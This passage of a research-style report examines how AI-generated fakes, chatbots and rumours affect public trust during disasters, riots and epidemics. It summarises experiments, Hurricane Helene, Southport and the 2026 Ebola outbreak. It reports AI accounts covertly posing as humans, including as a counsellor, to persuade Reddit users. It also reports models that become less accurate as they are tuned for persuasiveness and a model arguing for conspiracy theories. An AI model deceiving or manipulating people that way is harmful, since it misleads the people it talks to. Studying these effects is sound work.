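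By the same arithmetic, fabricated posts as persuasive as the flagged ones would have needed about 350 million views to match the 2.28 points. That is some 40 times the views the flagged posts had and 13% of all views of vaccine-related links. A few convincing fakes could conceivably get that many if they spread widely before anyone could check them. AI could also raise $e$ by making each post more persuasive, or help ordinary publishers produce more headlines like the one about the doctor, which no fact-checker would flag.

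In Pakistan, the rumour about sterilisation had circulated for years before 2011, but it took a true story about a doctor and the CIA to make more parents act on it. This suggests that a forger who waited for a real scandal would need to persuade people of much less than one who invented the whole story.

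## Experiments on whether AI content lowers trust

AI played no part in the scandals in Pakistan and the Philippines, so they don't show whether AI could cause a similar loss of trust. Since about 2020, researchers have run randomised experiments that show people AI-made material or a warning about it. Most measured whether people believed a particular video or headline. Some measured trust in the news media, but very few measured trust in a government or health agency, the kind of trust that matters most in an emergency.

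### How AI could lower trust

The most obvious way AI content could lower trust is by adding falsehoods. Ferrara expects people to use AI to write thousands of versions of a claim, test which ones spread best and send different versions to different groups. A correction may then miss the people who saw the version it corrects, and journalists and moderators will have more to check than they have time for.

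AI can also make people doubt things that are true. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had judged the video fake by looking at it, and forensic experts later found no sign that anyone had altered it.

Fakes of officials are a more direct threat to institutions. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted a recording that he said captured the head of Sudan's army arranging an attack on civilians. A Sudanese fact-checking group found that the recording was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyses the comments on the post, only 10.3% of which mentioned AI. People mostly rejected the recording because it clashed with their politics, and some who thought it was real explained it in a way that suited their side. People who comment on such posts are probably more partisan than those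 who don't, but a fake may do little to change opinions of an official whom most people already support or oppose.

Chatbots also make mistakes, and they attribute some of them to institutions. In a 2025 test by 22 public broadcasters, led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 45% of chatbots' answers about the news had at least one significant problem, most often with sources. Companies have since replaced those models with better ones. But someone who follows bad advice that a chatbot attributes to a health agency may still blame the agency. In *State of the Facts 2026*, an AP-NORC poll of 1,036 Americans, only 20% said it was easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate.

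Automated accounts can pose as members of the public and make it look as though most people have stopped believing a health agency. This could reduce compliance even among people who still trust the agency, because people copy their neighbours, as they did in American counties during COVID-19.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

The most informative field experiment took place at *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when its readers learned how hard it is to recognise AI-generated pictures. One of the researchers works for the newspaper.

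Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was AI-generated (left, right, both or neither). The control quiz showed pairs of real pictures and asked which countries they came from. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 88% of the questions about countries.

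Readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about disinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. They also trusted every source they rated a little less, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, the public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, Instagram, TikTok and X. Trust fell by about 0.05 standard deviations for a typical source and about 0.1 for an index combining them. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell from 2.91 to about 2.89, which is equivalent to one reader in fifty lowering their rating by one step.

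Yet over the next three days, the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% relative to the control group, with the increase coming mostly from people who already read it heavily. By the third week, the gain was under 1% and too small to distinguish from chance. Five months later, about 97% of the treatment group still subscribed, compared with 96% of the control group, which means about a third fewer cancellations.

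The difference in cancellations amounts to fewer than 40 people, because only about 6,000 readers could be matched to subscription records. The quiz also did not change how much readers said they would pay for news. A survey of a different group in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust, but nearly everyone in that group gave the newspaper the highest possible rating, so the result is weak evidence about less loyal readers. Campante and colleagues have since run a trial with about 150,000 subscribers, a third of whom received an article on spotting deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered video, images or audio). The trial's registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), gives no results.

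### Why a trusted source can gain

It may seem odd that people would read a newspaper more while trusting it less. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and each outlet gives them a noisy version of the truth. Let $\sigma_T$ be the variance of the errors in a trustworthy outlet and $\sigma_O$ the variance in another outlet, such as a social media feed. AI adds $\Delta$ to the noise everywhere, but the trustworthy outlet can check its pictures and sources and so lets in only a fraction $\alpha$ of it, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The difference in noise between the two outlets becomes

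$$(\sigma_O + \Delta) - (\sigma_T + \alpha\Delta) = (\sigma_O - \sigma_T) + (1-\alpha)\Delta.$$

As an invented example, suppose the newspaper starts with a variance of 2 and the feed with 4. AI adds 4 to the feed, but the newspaper keeps out three-quarters of that, so the newspaper's variance rises to 3 and the feed's to 8. Readers are right to trust the newspaper a little less than before, but they now have much more reason to read it instead of the feed.

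In the model, only outlets that are trustworthy enough gain, and readers know which ones those are. Subscribers to *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had already chosen a source and were paying for it. A health agency with a good reputation might benefit in the same way when rumours multiply. In Monrovia, few people trusted the government, so most would have had no reason to turn to it.

These readers relied on the newspaper slightly more even though they gave it slightly lower ratings, so a small fall in survey answers about trust may not mean that fewer people would follow advice.

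### The liar's dividend

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test how well politicians can escape a scandal by calling it fake. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals involving former politicians. Some then read an invented response from the politician. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while another blamed the politician's opponents for spreading the story.

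Both responses raised support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal. Compared with no response, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations for the first version and 0.21 for the second. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable.

Video was much harder to deny. In two experiments that each tested both responses, only one of the four results showed a gain for the politician. That gain came from blaming opponents in the November 2022 experiment, which ran just after an election, when party feeling may have been stronger. By then, 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021.

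The last of these experiments took place in the month ChatGPT came out. People have since seen far better fakes, which could make it easier to dismiss a real video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an early 2024 experiment on whether a false deepfake claim helps a politician caught on real video. The 182 participants, mostly students in Germany, watched real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more likely to think the video was manipulated.

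That effect is much larger than in the American experiments, but the comparison is with an apology, which amounts to admitting the offence. People may have rated the politician lower for confessing to being drunk at work. The researchers' own analysis supports this, because only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 of 1.22 points) was due to people being more likely to think the video was fake. A politician who just said "I wasn't drunk" might have gained nearly as much.

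In the American experiments, claiming that a story was fake worked better than apologising or staying silent, and at least as well as a plain denial. Liars have always been able to deny things, so AI adds to the dividend only the difference between "that's fake" and "that's not true", which may be small for written stories. Schiff and colleagues also found in another experiment that fact-checking could eliminate the liar's gain. In an emergency, this would help only if the check came before people had to act.

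### Warnings that make people doubt the truth

Journalists, schools and governments often warn people about deepfakes, and the warnings themselves may lower trust. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this in an early study, *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. In two experiments, people who had learned about deepfakes were no better at spotting manipulated political videos, but were more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, including real ones.

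Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, ran a similar experiment with generative AI. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadians to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a video on using the same tools to make a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four real and four AI-generated, had happened.

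People who saw the disinformation video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than people who saw no video. Since people called about half of all items fake, this is an increase of roughly four percentage points. The effect was similar for true and false items, so the video made people more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. Many of those who saw it wrote that they felt scared and no longer knew what to believe. The group that learned about the potato car fell in between and did not differ reliably from either of the other groups.

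The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. The analysis appears to treat each person's eight judgements as if they came from different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is, and a separate measure of each person's general tendency to answer "fake" did not differ significantly between the groups. But the direction of the result matches the earlier study, and even a small rise in suspicion does more harm than good when most news is true. Suppose 95% of items are true. If people reject four percentage points more of everything, then for every 500 items they see, they wrongly reject 19 more true ones and correctly reject only one more false one.

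Warnings about a specific fake do not always stop it from influencing people. In the experiment behind *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), participants watched a deepfake and then answered questions about the person's guilt. Most relied on the video even after a warning that it was fake, including people who said they believed the warning. Some may have thought that the task required them to use the video. PsyPost describes another set of experiments in which fact-checks made people less likely to think a deepfake of a politician was real but did not repair the politician's reputation. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week anyway. Such fading would help less in a hurricane than in an epidemic, because a fake that misleads people for one day can cover the whole period in which they decide whether to leave.

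### The case that the fear is overstated

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They considered concerns that AI would produce more misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each person.

On quantity, they argue that anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could read. Most are consumed by a small group who look for them, usually because the stories suit what they already believe. More supply has little effect if demand and attention stay the same. On quality, they argue that a crude fake or a real photograph with a false caption has often been enough to fool people, and that those who want to believe something don't ask for much realism. On tailoring, they argue that the sender of a personalised message also needs data about the person and a way to reach them, and that there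 was little evidence that tailoring makes messages much more persuasive.

The Facebook estimate for COVID-19 vaccines supports the first argument, because links that fact-checkers had flagged as false got only 0.3% of the views of vaccine-related links. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 review of the evidence on AI and elections, contrasts such findings with how worried the public is. In a survey of eight countries, 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Among AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information.

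The argument is strongest against the idea that more fakes automatically mean more false beliefs. It is weaker as a forecast because it treats demand and reach as fixed. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* estimates that misinformation and disinformation made up about 25% of posts in its TikTok sample, weighted by how many people saw them, up from about 20% in its first measurement. On YouTube the share rose from about 8.5% to 12%. These samples don't represent everything people watch, and the rise may not be due to AI. But the shares are far above 0.3%, which suggests that the low reach of falsehoods on Facebook in early 2021 may not hold for video platforms today.

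Tulin and colleagues also point out that AI can increase suspicion of the news without increasing the number of falsehoods people see. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument does not rule this out, since people can start doubting true items after only hearing about fakes.

### Persuasion and automated accounts

Later research clearly shows that AI can change people's minds. In experiments published in 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 different language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The models were more persuasive when they packed their messages with information, but training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't seem to make them much less persuasive. PsyPost reports an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues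 in which people found political messages persuasive even with such a label.

In the formula for the Facebook posts, this means AI can raise $e$, the effect of each view, especially when a view becomes a conversation. Reach is still limited because somebody has to start the conversation, and the participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a model. In an epidemic, people are more likely to ask a chatbot about a vaccine on their own, and the effect then depends on what the chatbot has learned to answer.

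Automated accounts could approach people unprompted. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, and some claimed to be people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, the accounts changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters, and nobody in the forum voiced a suspicion that they were AI. Moderators disclosed the experiment, users were outraged, and the researchers decided not to publish it. The forum attracts people who are unusually willing to change their minds, so the size of the effect would not carry over elsewhere, but users elsewhere would probably also fail to notice such accounts.

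Tulin and colleagues cite research by Wack and colleagues (2025) showing that generative AI had also increased the scale of certain real-world propaganda efforts. This counts against the claim that AI would not affect the quantity of propaganda, but it does not show that more people read or believed it.

None of these experiments measured trust in institutions. They make it more plausible that somebody could use AI to lower trust in a health agency, by persuading people one at a time or by faking a consensus against it, but they don't show that anyone has done so.

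### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can reduce false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* on 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group that talked to the model about something else, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated none false.

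This matters for emergencies because some of the most damaging rumours are conspiracy theories. In North Kivu, a third of people thought someone had fabricated the Ebola outbreak for money. In this experiment, evidence shifted conspiracy beliefs when it answered the particular reasons a person gave, contrary to the usual view that such beliefs serve a psychological need and evidence can't shift them. This is compatible with the Monrovia survey, where people doubted the government rather than the disease.

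Costello and colleagues then tested whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracies. In a study released in 2026, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the ordinary version was nearly as effective. People liked the model better when it argued for the conspiracy, and came to trust AI more. A second conversation correcting the claims reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies.

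Which effect is stronger therefore depends mainly on who instructs the model. Most people use a chatbot whose maker has reason to want accurate answers, so ordinary use may do more to correct rumours than to spread them. A government or political movement could instruct its own model differently, and users would have trouble noticing. Companies have since replaced the models used in both experiments, and newer ones are probably at least as persuasive in either direction.

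### Distrust of content and distrust of governments

*False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments to measure trust in government. In June 2023, the researchers randomly chose some of 303 Americans and 310 Singaporeans to see a social media post with a fake image of a collapsed bridge, which the caption placed near Detroit or in the west of Singapore. All participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

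Average distrust was 3.48 among Americans who saw the fake and 3.19 among those who didn't, a difference equal to about seven points on a 100-point scale. Singaporeans' distrust was about the same whether or not they had seen it. The researchers suggest that Americans are more ready to blame their government because their politics and media are more divided, while Singapore's media are close to the state and its citizens trust the government more.

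| Experiment | What people saw | Trust in | Change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campante and colleagues | Quiz on AI pictures | News sources and platforms | Down about 0.1 standard deviations |
| Schiff and colleagues | False claim that a true scandal was fake | News media | No consistent change |
| Grohmann and colleagues | False claim that a real video was a deepfake | News media | None detectable |
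| Ahmed and colleagues, United States | Fake image of a collapsed bridge | Government | Down 0.24 standard deviations |
| Ahmed and colleagues, Singapore | Fake image of a collapsed bridge | Government | None detectable |

The American result is the largest fall in trust in the table, but it is fragile. It was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers measured distrust with a single question straight after people saw the image. More importantly, the control group saw nothing. News of a real bridge collapse would presumably also make people trust the government less, so the experiment shows what happens when people believe a report of government failure, whether or not AI made it. AI now lets anyone illustrate such a failure when it hasn't happened.

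The other experiments in the table come closer to testing general doubt about AI, and their effect on trust in the media was small or absent. Grohmann and colleagues found that people who thought the real video was fake trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but distrust of the media may have led them to think so. None of these three experiments measured trust in governments or health agencies. If doubt about AI hardly affects trust in the media that carry the content, it should affect trust in the weather service even less.

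Polls show more distrust of official information, but they don't show how much of it is due to AI. In a poll reported by the Associated Press (Fortune, 2026), majorities of Americans had little or no trust in federal information about elections and politics, foreign affairs or the environment. Scepticism had grown over a few years, but a change of president can also cause such an increase. In the AP-NORC survey, 22% thought AI would make it easier to know which information about the government is true, and 35% thought it would make false information harder to correct.

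Doubt about online content can still affect how people respond to institutions, because institutions publish online too. Many people first see an official warning as a post or a forwarded screenshot. Someone who has learned to doubt these may trust the health agency as much as ever and still be unsure whether the message came from it. Taking time to check the agency's website or listen to the radio does little harm when the advice is to get vaccinated this month, but the delay could be dangerous when the advice is to leave within the hour.

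## AI fakes and rumours in recent disasters and riots

Most experiments on AI content measured how people reacted to a single video or quiz in calm conditions. In a real disaster, people have less time to check a claim and more reason to act on it, and they may have lost electricity and phone service. Recent storms, fires and riots give some idea of which false claims spread at such times, whether AI had much to do with them, and whether the claims slowed the response.

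### Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene came ashore in Florida on 26 September 2024, dropped as much as 30 inches of rain on western North Carolina and killed more than 230 people across the Southeast. Officials had little capacity to deal with rumours. In Rutherford County, one of the hardest-hit, emergency operators received over 500 missing-person requests within hours (Long 2026, *After the Flood Came the Lies*). The county's public transit director, Kerry Giles, had to take over the phones at the emergency centre, deal with reporters and tell residents where to find supplies.

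Many of the rumours concerned the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its head, Deanne Criswell, said the volume was "absolutely the worst I have ever seen", according to Lawfare. Samantha Montano, who had done disaster work for nearly 20 years, said much the same in West Hawaii Today's *Another hurdle in recovery from Helene* (2024). According to Brookings' *Fighting hurricane misinformation requires aggressive pushback*, false claims drew more than 160 million views in the days after the storms, though most viewers were presumably far from the flooding.

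| Claim | What was true | How it spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims would get only $750 | $750 was a first payment for urgent needs, and people could apply for much more | Posts and campaign speeches |
| FEMA had spent the storm money on migrants | Congress pays for migrant shelter through FEMA, from a separate budget | An advocacy group, Elon Musk, Republican lawmakers |
| Officials would seize land in Rutherford County to mine lithium | Officials had met to discuss the damage | Social media posts |
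| The government was withholding aid from Republicans | Nothing known at the time | Donald Trump |
| The government had made or steered the storm | Nothing | Social media posts and a member of Congress |
| A crying girl was sitting in a boat with a puppy | Floods had stranded many families | AI-generated picture |

The migrant story shows that these rumours needed little AI. According to New Lines Magazine's *How Hurricane Helene Spawned a Storm of Disinformation*, Musk shared a thread about it by the group America First Legal on 1 October. The next day the homeland security secretary announced that FEMA would run short of hurricane money that season, and several Republican lawmakers picked up the migrant story. The true announcement made the misleading story more believable, much as the news about the CIA did in Pakistan.

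The picture of the girl with the puppy was the best-known AI fake of the storm. A member of the Republican National Committee who had shared it left it up after learning it was fake, saying it stood for what people were going through. The picture may have strengthened the feeling that the government had abandoned people, but it contained no advice or instructions. The rumour about $750 gave people a reason not to apply for aid, and it would have worked equally well in any earlier hurricane.

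The clearest interruption came in mid-October, when FEMA stopped sending staff door to door in parts of North Carolina because of threats. Federal agencies had heard that truckloads of armed militia were hunting FEMA workers. The Rutherford County sheriff's office arrested one armed man, who had acted alone. He later said he had read on social media that FEMA was withholding supplies. So an online rumour probably helped cause a real threat, which a false report among officials then exaggerated. FEMA resumed the visits within days. In the meantime its staff worked from fixed sites, which were harder to reach for people with no car or a washed-out road.

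Officials and a resident described other harms. Criswell said the rumours were making people afraid to register for help. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, called them a distraction "at the expense of the hard-working first responders" in an interview quoted in Caldwell Journal's *Debunking Hurricane Helene Myths and Rumors*. Chuck Edwards, a Republican congressman from the area, published a list of rebuttals. In Atmos's *The Hurricane Conspiracies Made It Clear—We're Going Climate Delulu*, a resident said viral falsehoods had crowded out news from aid groups on what little internet connection there was.

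All of this evidence is testimony. It is credible, partly because Republicans were contradicting claims that helped their own side weeks before an election, but it doesn't show how many households went without aid or how many hours staff lost. FEMA keeps records of who registers, so researchers could compare neighbours with different politics, as Long, Chen and Rohla did for evacuation before Hurricane Irma. Without such a comparison, the Irma study remains the best measurement of how a false claim affected behaviour in an American hurricane.

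The rumour that FEMA was neglecting Republicans later gained some factual support. After Hurricane Milton hit Florida in October 2024, a FEMA supervisor told a team to skip homes with Trump signs, and staff passed over about 20 houses. FEMA fired the supervisor, who said the aim had been to avoid hostile encounters. If so, rumours had made residents hostile, the hostility had kept staff away, and their absence gave people a good reason to distrust the agency.

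Two years later, officials in North Carolina told Long that they were better prepared to deal with conspiracy theories. FEMA already ran a public page answering rumours during Helene. But federal capacity has shrunk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Your Anti-Disinformation Safety Chain for Danger Season*, counts thousands of job cuts in federal emergency management and notes that the nominee to lead FEMA, Cameron Hamilton, has admitted sharing misinformation about it. The group campaigns against the administration's policies, but the staff cuts are a matter of record, and they would weaken the next response even if everyone trusted FEMA.

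### Fires, floods and hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Similar rumours followed later disasters. People blamed the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 on government lasers, a story that had also circulated after the Maui fires of 2023. In July 2025, floods in Texas killed more than 130 people, and conspiracy theorists blamed a company that seeds clouds to produce rain. Its chief executive, Augustus Doricko, told AFP of multiple threats, Energy Daily reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 88% of the misleading posts it examined on X came from verified accounts, many of them trying to make money from the posts.

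In the Grist article *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, Bittle (2026) argues that disaster misinformation has never been so bad. He mostly blames social media companies that have stopped moderating, politicians who distort disasters, and understaffed agencies, rather than AI. Amber Silver, who studies disaster communication, told Bittle that victims urgently need facts and have almost no way to get them. After the Maui fires, a rumour spread that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. It drew on Hawaiians' memories of colonisation, so a fact sheet about the application form could not have answered it.

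Generative AI has made realistic video cheap to produce. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, fake footage of the storm spread widely, and the information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, asked people to listen to official channels instead. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) judged that one such video had little potential for harm. Many viewers believed it, but most lived outside the storm's path and could do nothing dangerous as a result. They said the same of a picture of a supercar that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires, because believing it would not change how anyone acted.

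Their reasoning is sound for a British audience, but it doesn't cover Jamaicans who got the same videos on WhatsApp while deciding whether to go to a shelter. For them, a video exaggerating the storm would presumably do less harm than one showing calm streets.

In November 2026 officials in Fannin County, Georgia, warned that AI-made falsehoods were complicating recovery from a flood, according to the local site The Atlanta Focal. As with Helene, this is the judgement of people on the scene, with no estimate of the delay.

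Chatbots can mislead people less visibly, for example when someone asks one whether it is safe to stay at home. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested a language model's answers against real alerts from the US National Weather Service. Without alert data, the model gave falsely reassuring answers in 26 of 69 cases (38%). These answers described ordinary conditions or said there was no immediate threat, though none said outright that the hazard posed no danger. When the model received the alerts, none of its answers to the same 69 cases were falsely reassuring.

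But with the alerts, it also raised false alarms in 28 of the 32 cases where no alert was in force. At that rate, if someone asked such a system about the weather on 100 days and a real alert was in force on five of them, it would warn wrongly on 83 of the other 95. The false alarms were counted with a fixed rule, while people checked the reassuring answers by hand, so some of the 28 may have been harmless advice to stay cautious. Telling the model explicitly when no alert applies would probably reduce the number.

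People learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. In Carnation, Washington, a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, with no AI involved. The mayor told Nautilus about driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else came. One resident said, "I just don't trust it anymore", and would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. A chatbot that gave false warnings could lower trust in the weather service in the same way, if users blamed the service for them.

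Real alerts can also feed rumours. In autumn 2026 a routine federal test, a nationwide flight shutdown and some banking failures led people online to predict an imminent catastrophe and tell Americans to stock up for 90 days. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) quotes the political scientist Joseph Uscinski, who warns against treating viral posts as a sign that more people believe in conspiracies. The same caution applies to nearly every view count given here.

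### Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls and wounded ten other people at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. English law restricts what the police may say before a trial and generally keeps suspects under 18 anonymous. The police gave the attacker's age and said he had been born in Cardiff. Within hours, social media posts gave him a false, Muslim-sounding name and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat.

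The police said the next day that the name was wrong. That evening a crowd attacked Southport's mosque and the officers guarding it, and over the following week rioters in more than twenty towns attacked the police, shops and hotels housing asylum seekers. A judge allowed the attacker's real name to be published on 1 August, but the worst weekend of violence came afterwards, when the facts no longer mattered much to the rioters.

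AI had very little to do with the start of the 2024 rumour. Somebody made up a name, which takes a few seconds to type, and others repeated it. AI-generated pictures of knife-carrying Muslim men circulated during the riots, but the rumour was already established by then. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe riots as having slow causes, such as years of hostility toward a group, and a trigger that turns hostility into violence. On that account, AI could contribute to both, by repeating hostile images for years or by supplying the trigger, though neither contribution was needed in 2024.

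The silence also damaged trust in the police, and better information would not have fully prevented this. Critics accused the police of hiding the truth. In October prosecutors added charges over the poison ricin and an al-Qaeda training manual, which police had found in searches weeks earlier. The authorities had legal reasons for the delay, but they had held back information the public wanted, so the suspicion wasn't baseless.

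Police have since tried to release information sooner. When a driver hit a crowd at Liverpool's football parade in May 2025, the same force announced within a few hours that it had arrested a 53-year-old white British man. No riots followed, but this doesn't show that the quick announcement prevented them, because the suspect's identity gave anti-migrant activists nothing to use. In August 2025, new national guidance encouraged forces to consider releasing the ethnicity and nationality of suspects in high-profile cases.

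### AI disinformation in Britain since the riots

Full Fact, Britain's main fact-checking charity, found confirmed or suspected AI in 112 of its checks between January 2025 and March 2026. That was 24% of the total, up from about 8% a year earlier. For the October 2026 study, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues collected all 112, mostly by searching Full Fact's website for mentions of AI.

The sample includes only claims that fact-checkers chose to check, which tend to be prominent, harmful and possible to disprove, so it can't show how common AI fakes are in what people see. Not all 112 cases were definitely AI. Fact-checkers were certain in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. In the rest, they called AI use likely or possible, or did not say how likely it was. Voice recordings were the hardest to judge because a skilled human impersonator could have produced them.

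The researchers then counted a claim as potentially harmful only if it was substantially false, acting on it would have consequences, enough people believed it, and those people had the means and motive to act.

| Result | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong only in minor ways | 17 |
| False, but acting on it would not matter | 19 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| Believers could not or would not act on it | 6 |
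| Substantive potential for harm | 46 |

Even among the 22 claims that at least a million people viewed, more than half had little or no potential for harm. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had 1.8 million views, but the comments were overwhelmingly sceptical.

Only three of the 112 had real potential to make people trust the police less and be less willing to deal with them. Two were pictures of police officers kneeling in front of a group of Muslims, and one was a video of a soldier berating a police officer for failing to stop "invaders". One of the kneeling pictures had almost 160,000 views on X.

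The researchers say that the conditions for harm were present, but they don't claim that the images lowered trust in the police. Nobody measured that trust before or after people saw the images. The case that they could lower it relies on experiments in which repetition makes claims more believable, and on a study linking newspaper campaigns to Euroscepticism in England. It's reasonable to extend those findings to AI images of the police, but only by analogy.

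They also say that the 94 substantially false claims gave the public more reason to distrust information in general, but this follows from how they define the effect and is not new evidence. They cite a 2020 study of four countries in which people who felt disinformed about COVID-19 were less likely to follow health guidance. This comes close to linking disinformation to compliance, although people who already rejected the guidance may have been more likely to say they had been lied to.

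Fake announcements in the voice of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, were much more common in the sample. They set out false rules, such as fines for using the heating after 9pm or a limit of two flights a year. The same technique could be used to issue a false evacuation order.

British police have also harmed their own reputation with AI. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police apologised for an AI error in the evidence used to justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans from a match in Birmingham. That error gave people a better reason to distrust the force than a fake picture of officers kneeling did.

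### Emergency alerts written with AI

Emergency managers could use AI to improve official alerts, many of which are badly written. Snair, Miller and Erwin's *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* gives a simulated example about an ammonia leak from a derailed train. It tells people in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning that anyone in the danger area should go indoors and stay there. Even a resident who trusted the county completely might not understand it. The boil-water order in Gideon suggests that making alerts clearer might save more people than making them more trusted.

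Most agencies forbid their staff to use generative AI, but Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that experts think its use is already widespread in state and local offices. Bittle's main example is from October 2026, around the time Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. To draw attention to the local risk, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. The manager published the graphic, and a meteorologist noticed that it was meteorologically wrong.

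Here the institution itself published the false information in good faith, so public scepticism about strangers' posts would not have protected people who relied on it. Using AI to reword a warning that a forecaster has already written is probably safer than using it to produce the forecast, since an official can compare the two texts in a minute.

Readers seem willing to accept emergency messages written by AI. In a University of Texas study described by Texas Connect (2025), AI-written messages made people more concerned than human-written ones, which tended to make them feel safe. People also often rated the AI messages as more credible. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, argues that concern is more useful because people who feel safe may not prepare. The study measured feelings and ratings but did not establish whether anyone would leave home sooner.

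AI can also help officials understand what is happening before they write anything. Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes software that filters and sorts disaster reports to help emergency staff find relevant ones quickly. In the first hours after Helene, a transit director in Rutherford County was answering the phones while hundreds of people reported relatives missing. A tool that sorted those reports could have improved the response without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

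## The Ebola epidemic of 2026 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

On 15 May 2026 the Congolese government declared an outbreak of Ebola in Ituri, a north-eastern province next to North Kivu. During the epidemic of 2018 to 2020 in North Kivu, many people doubted that the disease existed, and attackers damaged treatment centres. Since then, AI has made it easy for anyone with a phone to fake a photograph, a voice or a video. The new epidemic therefore gives some idea of how much distrust harms a response today, and how much AI adds to that harm.

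### The course of the epidemic

The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer type of Ebola than the one behind the two earlier epidemics. According to a briefing by ACAPS (2026), a group that analyses humanitarian crises, the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment at the outset, and laboratories could test only a limited number of samples. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, warned on 1 June that the virus may have been spreading for up to three months before anyone identified a case.

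Laboratories had confirmed 60 cases by 20 May and 3,200 by late July. Mercy Corps' *DRC Ebola Cases Near 2018–2020 Outbreak Total in Just Over Ten Weeks* puts the July figure at 96% of the total for the 2018 to 2020 epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces by 2 December. The death toll is well over twice that of the 2018 to 2020 epidemic and more than half that of the West African one.

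The epidemic has stopped accelerating, at least in the official figures. The country added roughly 80 cases a day between late July and 7 September, when WHO counted 6,757 cases, and has added about 67 a day since then. The epidemic is steady rather than shrinking, and WHO still describes transmission as high.

### Surveys of trust

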